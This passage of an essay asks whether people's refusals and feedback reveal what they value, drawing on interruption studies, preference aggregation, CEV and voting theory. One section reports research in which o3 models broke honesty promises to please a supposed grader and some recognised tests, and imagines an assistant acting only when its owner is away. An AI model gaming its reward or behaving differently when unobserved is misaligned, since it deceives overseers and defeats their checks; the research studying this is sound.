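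The same sensitivity is a problem for anyone who treats refusals as a direct record of values. Someone watching a machine may react to what it has done so far or to what will happen if it continues. An assistant that displays "12 boxes cleared" might draw fewer objections than one that displays "3 boxes you can't get back", even if both do the same thing and their owners have the same values.

### What people stop AI agents for

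In an early experiment on refusals, Saunders and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an AI learn to play Atari games and block moves that would be catastrophic. The researchers had defined the catastrophes beforehand, so whenever the person intervened, they were rejecting a harm. People now interrupt AI agents during ordinary work, mostly for reasons other than preventing harm.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by their likely cause:

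| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

None of these common reasons clearly involves rejecting a harm, though a correction may sometimes prevent one. The other 32% of interruptions had less common causes, which could include harms. A developer who treated every interruption as evidence of a bad outcome would usually be wrong.

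Experience also changes what an interruption means. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, but they also let the agent run without any approvals more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20%. Anthropic suggests that they have switched from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed. If so, silence from an experienced user who is watching is better evidence than a click from a new user who approves everything. But some users who turn approvals off have probably stopped watching.

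Objections after the event reveal more, because people usually say what went wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected or resisted a coding agent. In 90.5% of them, the only harm to the programmer was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. The programmer was the one harmed in most cases, as the argument for refusals requires, but the harm was usually a few wasted minutes.

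The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit rule. Such an objection adds little about what the person wants, because she had already stated the rule. Objections are more informative when the instructions had a gap and the agent filled it wrongly, which happened in about one episode in eight. Even then, Tang and colleagues draw conclusions only about instructions and intentions, because they consider chat logs too weak as evidence of preferences or values.

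People seem to object less reliably to harms that fall on others. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security check on the code programmers saved after working with agents. When the agent had written practically all of it, the check found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when the programmer had written everything. Yet programmers pushed back about equally often in both cases. Many of these flaws would harm the software's future users. But programmers may not have noticed them, so we can't tell from these figures whether they would have objected had they known.

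Many people say nothing even when a failure affects them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to examine 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. By the models' classification, 63% had gone wrong in some way, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. That second figure exaggerates people's reluctance to complain, because in most of the conversations the user sent only one message and so wrote nothing after seeing the reply. In longer conversations, the share was 50%.

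Potts and Sudhof also had models from 2026 answer 2,000 of the old messages. Failures were much rarer, but most were still invisible. The second finding is weak evidence about users, because the test used only single messages and no user was there to object to the new replies.

Skilled users are much more likely to object to a failure than unskilled users. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least skilled users and 22.1% among the most skilled. If both groups suffered the same number of failures, the most skilled users would account for about 84% of the visible ones. A developer who learned from complaints would then mostly learn what skilled users dislike.

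### Agreement about harm, and its strength

People are less likely to agree on the cases that developers need annotators to judge than on harms that almost everyone would reject, such as an assistant setting fire to the house. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets used to train models to be safe. They give the example of a user who is tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply tells him to see a doctor at once because he may have depression, diabetes or a brain tumour. Another assures him that he is healthy. An annotator's choice depends on whether they care most about accuracy, referring people to experts or keeping patients calm, and the instructions do not specify which matters most. Buyl and colleagues find that annotators have a great deal of discretion in such choices and often use it arbitrarily.

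PluriHarms offers some support for the claim about agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues examined four pairs of requests in which, by their analysis of the content, one request was more harmful than the other. Only 8% of annotators' paired ratings clearly reversed that order. People may therefore agree fairly well about which of two harms is worse, while disagreeing with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about how bad each one is. A refusal depends on the second kind of judgement, because the person has to decide whether the harm is bad enough to stop. To test the claim properly, a researcher would ask the same people to pick the best and the worst of the same options, then compare how much they agreed on each.

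Counting refusals also gives a trivial objection the same weight as a serious one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that comparisons have the same defect. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 to the developer, and model B improves the style of two other answers, each improvement worth 0.2. Model B wins two comparisons to one, although its improvements are worth only 0.4 in total. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model the developer would most prefer.

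The Bradley–Terry formula infers the size of a difference between two answers from how consistently people choose one over the other. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. A shout rejecting a harm also doesn't show how serious the harm is.

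Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one option is, not just which is better. They asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. After rescaling, replacing an error message with a proper answer about data structures was worth 6.34, while switching to a slightly more formal account of the nuclear family was worth 0.13. Stating an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer.

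A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. It had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of number it had to predict, but it would have gained nothing if the amounts had been pure noise. Models fine-tuned with the payment data also did better on standard tests of which answers people prefer.

The owner of the letters could give similar feedback if the assistant asked what she would pay to have them back. That would help distinguish a mild objection from a serious one, which her shout can't do. But the people in the study paid nothing, and stated amounts can be as unstable as other answers. The amounts also depend on wealth, since a poor owner might offer £5 for letters that a rich one would buy back for £500. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each person's amounts by how much those amounts typically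 vary, but this also removes any real difference between someone who cares intensely about everything and someone who cares mildly.

### Approval that people later regret

Some harms are pleasant at the time, so people approve of them instead of rejecting them, as OpenAI found with GPT‑4o's flattery. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for other such harms by searching 1.5 million conversations with Claude for any that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

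In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, so a thumbs-up was slight evidence of harm. If users gave a thumbs-up to 80% of harmful conversations and 70% of harmless ones, a thumbs-up would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.14 in 1,000. Few developers would notice such a small effect, but training a system to get thumbs-ups would push it toward harmful conversations.

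The results don't show that people approve because a conversation is harmful. Many of these users had asked for reassurance or a ready-made decision and were pleased to get it, and some may really want to defer to an AI. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, training on comparisons does not reliably remove the problem. On artificial test cases, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

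One remedy would be to wait and ask people later whether they were glad. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that the AI had written or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users had adopted elaborate false beliefs with the AI's encouragement and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of those users expressed no regret, because they still held the beliefs.

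Later regret would therefore identify the embarrassing message but miss most of the delusions. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only when the user expressed it later in the same conversation, so they will have missed some regret in both groups. But waiting longer helps only if something corrects the user's beliefs in the meantime.

Users' refusals are no better at revealing harms of this kind. Users seldom pushed back in these conversations, and the more an AI tells people what they want to hear, the less reason they have to stop it. In the ten million homes, someone who is tired after work may be grateful when the assistant suggests a quiet evening. The assistant would then receive approval for remarks that kept her from visiting a friend.

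### When feedback becomes the target

Feedback can become misleading because of what training does to the AI, as well as for the human reasons discussed so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model learns to do what its developers want or whatever its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them.

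Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

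| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With a grader known to reward honesty, training reduced how often the model broke the promise from 24% to 9%. With the other documents, the late version broke it 87% of the time. A developer who ran only the first test would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The drop was evidence of what the model expected the grader to reward, and much weaker evidence that it would stay honest elsewhere.

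Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste in programming style over that of users or developers. Their behaviour changed much less during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so the late version had not simply become more suggestible. Training a different model, gpt‑oss‑120b, to cheat on tests similarly raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures may not apply to the released model.

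The grader in these experiments was a program, but in RLHF a reward model built from people's feedback has the same role. Refusals could become a target in the same way. An assistant trained to avoid being stopped might learn to leave treasured letters alone, or it might learn to clear cupboards while the owner is at work. Either would almost eliminate her shouts. After such training, a fall in shouts would no longer be good evidence that the assistant understood her better, because it might only have learned to act when she was out.

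In Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiment, a person watched the AI player for about four hours, then handed over to a program trained to imitate her interventions. The program prevented every catastrophe when catastrophes were easy to recognise. In a harder game, the AI player found situations that the program misjudged, and the program did not prevent some catastrophes.

A developer can keep refusals useful as evidence by leaving some of them out of training and using them only to check the finished system. For the assistant, that might mean comparing what it throws out when the owner is watching and when she is away, and asking her about both. The check works only if the system behaves as it would if it weren't being checked. When Højmark and colleagues described a grader's preferences openly in a prompt, some models recognised the test, and one sided with users on the grounds that graders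 would reward this.

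## Whether a population has values that feedback could reveal

Philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own, but they can all identify the person who is supposed to hold it. It is harder to identify who holds the values of a household, and harder still for ten million households.

Suppose the owner of the letters lives with three other adults, who all want the cupboard cleared. If the majority decides, the household wants the letters gone. If each member decides about their own belongings, it wants them kept. It probably also wants them kept if the strongest preference decides, since the other three care only mildly about clearing the cupboard. The assistant could know exactly what each of the four wants and still not know what the household wants, because that depends on the rule for combining their preferences.

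### The argument that a group wants nothing by itself

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg argues that no population has a collective view until someone supplies a rule for combining its members' views. Individuals can complain that a rule is bad for them, but on his account it makes no sense to say that the rule misrepresents what humanity wants.

Cederborg compares a group and its members to a person and that person's cells. Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and would prefer that his cells not stay alive afterwards. An AI that does what Gregg wants will therefore destroy every cell in his body, and it would be a mistake to take this as proof that the AI had malfunctioned or misread him. Gregg and his cells often benefit from the same things, such as a seat belt, but they are different kinds of thing, and what Gregg wants can be very bad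 for his cells. Cederborg thinks people make the same mistake about groups. When they hear that an AI serving humanity would harm individuals, they assume that a better account of what humanity wants would fix the problem.

The comparison is imperfect because cells have no wishes, while any plausible rule derives a group's wishes from those of its members. We would therefore expect a group to treat its members better than Gregg treats his cells, but Cederborg's other example shows how it can fail to.

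Cederborg imagines a man, Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and an AI could change him without side effects. People disagree about nothing else, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody, including Dave, has any view about personal autonomy. An AI that does what this group wants will change Dave, but an AI that gives each person a real say in its goals for that person will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that an AI cannot both serve a group and guarantee each member such a say. He considers the guarantee essential for a very powerful AI, which could get around most constraints if it had the goal of hurting someone.

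What happens to Dave depends heavily on the stipulation about autonomy. In a real population, many people would object to altering him, and most rules would give their objection some weight. But Dave's safety would then depend on how many people objected and how much weight they got. A designer could instead adopt a rule that ignores people's wishes about each other's habits, and call the result "what the group wants". Cederborg would reject that description, but the description doesn't affect whether the rule protects Dave.

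### People who cannot know what they want alone

In an online discussion of this argument, a commenter reversed the comparison with cells, saying that people work together to make up a group much as cells work together to make up a person. The commenter also doubted that anyone could work out one person's considered wishes by studying that person alone, because people find out what they want by deliberating with those they intend to live among. Those people depend on others in turn, so the calculation would eventually have to include everyone on Earth.

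Cederborg accepted that this might be true but saw no conflict with his own claim, because a cell might also be impossible to understand in isolation and the person's wishes could still lead to its destruction. The commenter offered to bet any amount against this in their own case, because they regard their cells as a beautiful work of evolution and would refuse any future that lost the information in them. Cederborg admitted that he had misjudged the commenter, but replied that whether someone's cells would survive is still a question of fact about that person, which nobody can settle by definition.

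His answer seems right, and it applies equally to groups. A married couple may be unable to say what they want without each other, and each may care most about the other's happiness, yet they can still disagree about whether to move abroad. Caring about others gives people a reason to seek agreement but doesn't ensure they reach it.

### Groups that already have rules

Real groups often have a way of settling disagreements before an AI designer gets involved. In most households, the letters would stay because they belong to the owner, and nobody would suggest a vote.

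In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent, with beliefs and goals that it acts on fairly consistently. Suppose a company's three directors will withdraw the assistant's update if it has reduced users' visits to friends and losing those visits harms users. One director believes both, another believes only that visits have fallen, and the third believes only that losing visits does harm. Two out of three accept each reason, but only one favours withdrawal. If the company normally votes on each reason and accepts the conclusion that follows from them, its view is that it should withdraw the update, although most of its directors disagree.

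List and Pettit therefore agree with Cederborg that a group needs a procedure. But on their account the group itself can maintain the procedure, so an outsider can misread the company's view as easily as a person's. The users in the ten million homes have never met, share only a product, and have no such procedure.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that a people could share a will before anyone counted votes. In *The Social Contract* (1762) he distinguished the will of all, which is the sum of everyone's private wishes, from the general will, which aims at the common good. For example, every driver might like to be exempt from the speed limit, but all of them have reason to want one that applies to everyone. For Rousseau, a vote is evidence of the general will, and citizens on the losing side learn that they were mistaken about what it was. He had in mind a small self-governing state whose citizens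 share a common life, so the idea doesn't transfer easily to humanity or to a company's customers. It does suggest that a developer will get different answers by asking people what they want for themselves than by asking what would be good for everybody.

A third position is that populations manage without shared values. According to *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, societies get people to behave well through formal and informal institutions, not by giving them the same preferences. These institutions classify conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, and people adjust. An AI assistant could learn these classifications, and would then know to leave the letters alone. It would have less guidance on whether it may discourage visits to friends, because few societies have settled customs about what a machine may suggest.

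### Extrapolating one person and extrapolating humanity

The best-known proposal for finding out what humanity wants comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, rather than what they want now. He called these hypothetical wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

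The idea starts with one person. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is therefore for box B, even though he chose box A. Other cases take more steps. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he became the person he hopes to be, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of his volition. An extrapolation deserves less trust when the result is hard to predict, contradicts itself, or would be hard for the present Fred to understand. So far this resembles the informed and reflective accounts of a person's true values, with an AI doing the reflection.

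To move from Fred to humanity, the AI extrapolates everyone, including how people would influence one another as they grew wiser together. It then looks for wishes on which the results agree. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

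Cederborg's objection is that the two kinds of extrapolation start from different things:

| | One person | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| What exists beforehand | Someone who already wants things | Billions of people who want different things |
| What remains if the designer changes nothing | Her present wishes | No single set of wishes |
| What the designer has to choose | How to improve her knowledge and reasoning | The same, and also whom to count and how to settle disagreements |
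| Who can say that the result is wrong | The person herself | Individuals, each on their own behalf |

People disagree about whom to count. Arbital proposes counting everyone now alive and leaving out animals and the dead, partly because this is a simple boundary that people could agree on. A commenter on the page lists rival proposals, including weighting people by their present influence, counting everyone who has ever lived, and counting future generations, and doubts that any of these is the obvious choice.

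Arbital defends CEV as a way of helping many people at once, which doesn't require the group to have a mind of its own. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should bring one they both like. If there isn't one, you might flip a coin. This is a sensible reply, but somebody still has to choose the rule, even if the rule is to flip a coin.

Where extrapolated people agree almost completely, the choice of rule matters much less, because most reasonable rules give the same answer. Cederborg's objection therefore applies least in the cases where CEV would act most confidently. The number of such cases is unknown, and *Time to think about ASI constitutions* criticises CEV for relying on strong assumptions about convergence. Agreement also doesn't protect the person it is directed against, as in Dave's case, where almost everyone agrees.

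Yudkowsky saw this danger. He considered an AI that would serve each person's volition separately, but rejected it as a starting point because it would permanently fix who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. A collective process could later choose to give everyone their own sphere, but separate spheres could not vote to become a collective. He admitted that CEV did not rule out the possibility that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish even on reflection and disenfranchise the other 20%. In 2023 he also accepted Cederborg's objection to a version in which people's delegates would negotiate. The two largely agree about the risk to individuals, but Cederborg thinks it disqualifies any AI that takes its goals from a group.

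### How much harder a group is than one person

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks it is difficult to align AI even with a single household. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), he describes a domestic robot serving a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. He argues that the robot cannot please them all and would face the same feuds and hidden agendas as a human butler.

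In an online exchange, Miller and a commenter called harfe compared three tasks: aligning a powerful AI with one person, aligning it with a group from scratch, and extending a solution for one person to a group. They agreed that all three are hard and that the second is the hardest. But harfe thought that aligning with one person was much harder than extending the solution to a group, and that researchers should therefore work on it first and give it more resources. Miller suspected that the extension was harder.

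Both views are consistent with the rankings that harfe and Miller share. If aligning with a group from scratch takes 10 units of effort, harfe might expect the individual case to take 8 and the extension to the group 2, while Miller might expect 4 and 6.

Miller argues from game theory that no single agent can represent the collective interests of a group whose members' interests conflict, except in special cases such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. He also thinks developers already learn individual preferences fairly well, as product recommendations show. He worries that researchers who had solved the individual case would wrongly expect their solution to work for groups, and that whoever controlled the AI's design and training would end up controlling everyone else.

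The example of recommendations is weak, because predicting what someone will buy is much easier than finding out what she values, let alone getting a powerful AI to act on it. So harfe's estimate seems nearer the truth for the individual case. Miller's point about conflict is stronger, but it concerns a different kind of difficulty. Nothing in game theory prevents an AI from carrying out a compromise, and another participant suggested that people with irreconcilable values might divide up the available resources. But a compromise isn't something the whole group wanted all along. Extending alignment to a group may be the easier task if it means finding a fair compromise, but it is impossible if it means finding a common interest where none exists.

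### Shared words and different meanings

How much people's values conflict is partly an empirical question. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had written two to five sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave and what to avoid. The answers come from PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found unstable ratings. A researcher coded which values each person requested or opposed.

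Truthfulness was the most common request. It appeared in 49% of answers, and nobody opposed it. The next most common, a group of qualities including helpfulness and friendliness, appeared in 23%. Most people who wanted truthfulness just asked for facts or accuracy, but those who explained what they meant differed. Some wanted the AI to present every side and let them judge. Others wanted reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group wanted peer-reviewed or fact-checked claims. Some wanted the truth even when it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

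These requests conflict when someone asks about a disputed subject. If a user asks whether a vaccine is safe, an AI that reports the expert consensus will satisfy the second group, but the last may see it as a censor. In one conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, a user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

Most people didn't say what they meant by truth, so the study can't show how many hold each view. The answers were also brief and written without much reflection. A second person independently coded a tenth of them, and the two coders agreed only moderately. A defender of shared values could add that these people all want true beliefs and disagree only about how to get them. More knowledge might then bring them closer, as CEV assumes, but the survey can't test this because each person answered only once.

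Even a wish that people share may not show in their feedback. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the same dataset and found 12 replies that contained factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the answer with the most errors. Training on those choices would move a model away from accuracy, the quality that people most often said they wanted.

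### Agreement about what to refuse

People who replied to Miller's post argued that alignment doesn't need agreement on everything. One pointed out that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death, and another thought it would be enough to rule out a range of horrible outcomes such as human extinction. Miller answered that some anti-natalists and environmental extremists favour extinction. These groups are small, so his answer refutes the claim that everyone opposes extinction but does little to weaken the claim that almost everyone does. He also accepted that people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, assault as worse than theft, and theft as worse than voluntary trade.

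A group can also respect its members' refusals without their agreeing on anything. Suppose ten friends are choosing among 100 restaurants, and each refuses three that nobody else minds. That leaves 70 restaurants acceptable to everyone, but if each friend has a different favourite, no choice can give them all what they most want. Respecting every refusal gets harder as the group grows, since 34 people refusing three each could rule out all 100.

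Yudkowsky built a similar asymmetry into CEV. The AI would need less agreement to steer away from a narrow set of futures than to steer towards one, and should "listen carefully for 'no.'" The asymmetry is a precaution in case the extrapolation goes wrong, not evidence that people agree more about what to refuse.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's counts offer some evidence on that question:

| What people wrote about | Wanted it | Had mixed or unclear views | Opposed it |
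|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping people safe from danger | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| An AI that seems human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say or do | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| An AI that is biased or influences users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

The counts don't show that people agree more on what they refuse than on what they request. Of the people who mentioned bias or influence, 94% opposed it, but everyone who mentioned truthfulness wanted it. The counts can't settle the question, though, because the coding recorded many refusals as requests. For example, someone who told the AI not to discriminate counted as asking for equality. A request for truthfulness can also be a refusal of invented answers.

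What people say they don't want can hide disagreement, just as their requests can. Respondents who objected to bias blamed Western, left-wing or right-wing views, so an answer that one of them found neutral might seem slanted to another. People also disagreed about guardrails. Some wanted the AI to refuse dangerous requests and others rejected those refusals as censorship, so no single setting would satisfy both groups.

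The figures on influence are still encouraging for the developer of the home assistant. Many of those who objected wanted the AI to leave decisions to them, and an assistant that discourages people from seeing their friends does the opposite. The respondents were English-speaking online workers, and more than four-fifths of them didn't mention influence. But if the users in the ten million homes resemble the respondents who mentioned it, very few would want an assistant that steers them away from their friends, though they might disagree about whether mentioning the rain counts as steering.

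## How many people's refusals become one decision

Suppose 100 people share a building and an assistant that looks after it, and any one of them can stop any of its actions by objecting. If each person independently objects to a harmless action by mistake 1% of the time, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the residents will block about 63% of harmless actions. Requiring a majority to object would make such accidents practically impossible. But if the assistant is about to throw out three residents' belongings, objections from those three won't be enough to stop it.

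Thresholds in between do better. Suppose each of the three notices the harm and objects 90% of the time, while the other 97 object only by mistake:

| Objections needed to stop the assistant | Chance of blocking a harmless action | Chance of blocking a harm to three people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 89% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 51 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

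A threshold of two or three objections looks sensible only for a building and a harm of this size. In the ten million homes, the same error rate would produce about 100,000 mistaken objections to any update, give or take a few hundred. If the threshold were high enough to allow for those mistakes, three people with a real complaint could not block an update. The table also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If a false rumour made all 100 residents object together 1% of the time, they would block a harmless action only 1% of the time under any threshold, so a veto would block far fewer harmless actions than the table shows.

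Many decisions need no threshold, because the developer can let each owner decide about her own letters. The developer needs a rule when one decision covers everyone, such as whether to release an update.

### What pooling is good for

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that combining many people's input makes a system fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to give more accurate answers to questions of fact and to reduce the chance of missing something important.

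The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be more accurate than its members. If 101 people each judge correctly 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A group is also more likely than one person to notice a harm. If each of 100 people independently has a 5% chance of noticing it, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will.

These two arguments support different rules. Majority voting improves on individual judgement only if people are right more often than not. When each person has a 5% chance of noticing the harm, a majority will practically never object to it, so the vote does worse than one resident picked at random. A low threshold is better for spotting harms and a majority is better for judging them once everyone has looked, so the building could let any resident pause the assistant, then have all of them examine what it was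 doing and vote. This would deal with most mistaken objections, but it would not help the three residents if the other 97 looked carefully and still didn't care.

### Choosing among more than two options

Stopping and carrying on are only two options, and majority voting handles two options without contradiction. Difficulties start when the residents have to decide what the assistant should do instead. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, who might here be residents ranking three plans:

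| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting methods pick three different winners from the same residents' rankings. The Borda count gives a plan two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the plan with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method compares the plans two at a time and finds a cycle in which A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. It discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins.

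In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can remove every problem of this kind. He asked for a rule that always produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people submit. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too, and the group's order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. In the example, the Borda count fails the last condition because it ranks B above A, but A beats B if plan C is withdrawn.

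A voting rule that can fail on some rankings may still work well on the ones people actually have, so Arrow's theorem does not mean that every vote gives a bad result. If the options lie on a single scale, such as how much the assistant may say about a user's private life, and everyone prefers options nearer their own ideal, majority voting produces no cycles. The theorem also applies only to rankings, so a developer who could compare the strength of different people's preferences would have more information for combining them.

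Another way to deal with a cycle is to choose at random, with odds that depend on the margins. Halpern and colleagues describe a method called maximal lotteries, which sets the odds so that no other plan or mixture of plans would beat them on average. For the 23 residents, the odds are 64% for B, 27% for A and 9% for C. Choosing at random may suit a chatbot, which already varies its answers, better than a decision about whose belongings to throw away.

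Groups can also contradict themselves about facts and reasons. The three company directors who had to decide whether to withdraw the assistant's update are an example of what philosophers call the discursive dilemma:

| | Have visits fallen? | Does losing visits harm users? | Withdraw the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
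| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons but rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining people's judgements can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements and treats all people and all propositions alike. An AI that learned from the directors' final votes would keep the update, while one that learned from their reasons would withdraw it. Asking people why they refused something helps a developer understand each of them, but it can reverse the group's decision.

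### The voting rule inside RLHF

Developers who train on pooled comparisons are using an aggregation rule, even if they didn't mean to choose one. Halpern and colleagues show that in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, standard RLHF ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, by how often each beats a randomly chosen rival. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted rate, ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

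Suppose an assistant can stay silent about a user's friendships (A), discuss them when asked (B), or volunteer its opinion (C). Of 100 annotators, 55 rank these A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Behaviour | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: say nothing | 110 | 0 | 110 | 55% |
| B: discuss when asked | 55 | 90 | 145 | 72.5% |
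| C: volunteer an opinion | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B gets the highest reward. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid what people most dislike, because 45 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability, and mention the standard criticism that it rewards blandness.

Small technical decisions can change the winner. Many developers replace the split of opinion on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. In this example, the model would then learn that A beats both rivals, and A would win. Taking the majority's choice replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win, though a developer might see it as cleaning up noisy data.

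Near-duplicate answers can also change the ranking. Suppose the language model produces nine versions of B with slightly different wording, and annotators are evenly split between any two of them. Each version now wins only 54.5% of its comparisons, because most of them are against near-copies. A still wins 55%, so it moves into first place although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide when two answers count as close.

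Real reward models differ from the ideal case because they score new answers by features they share with old ones. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, reports that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, standard RLHF can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The proof does not establish how often this happens. Every standard voting method respects unanimous preferences, and Micha describes an alternative to standard RLHF that does so for these reward models.

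Collecting only one comparison from each person also hides how opposition is distributed. If annotators are split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or each half may find the other's choice intolerable. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to distinguish these populations, under fairly mild assumptions. That works only if the developer records which comparisons came from the same person.

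### Majorities, threats and universal vetoes

When the AI is very powerful, the choice of rule can matter far more. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a hypothetical 51% majority that agrees about everything and thinks it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Many voting theorists favour rules that always choose an option if it beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Any such rule would have the AI hurt the 49%, regardless of how little the majority cares or how much the minority suffers.

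Ordinary politics also uses majority votes, but a majority with only a weak wish to persecute a large minority will not risk a civil war to do it. Cederborg argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk. A vote among the home assistant's users is less dangerous because customers can leave and courts can intervene, but the vote itself still gives the three residents no protection.

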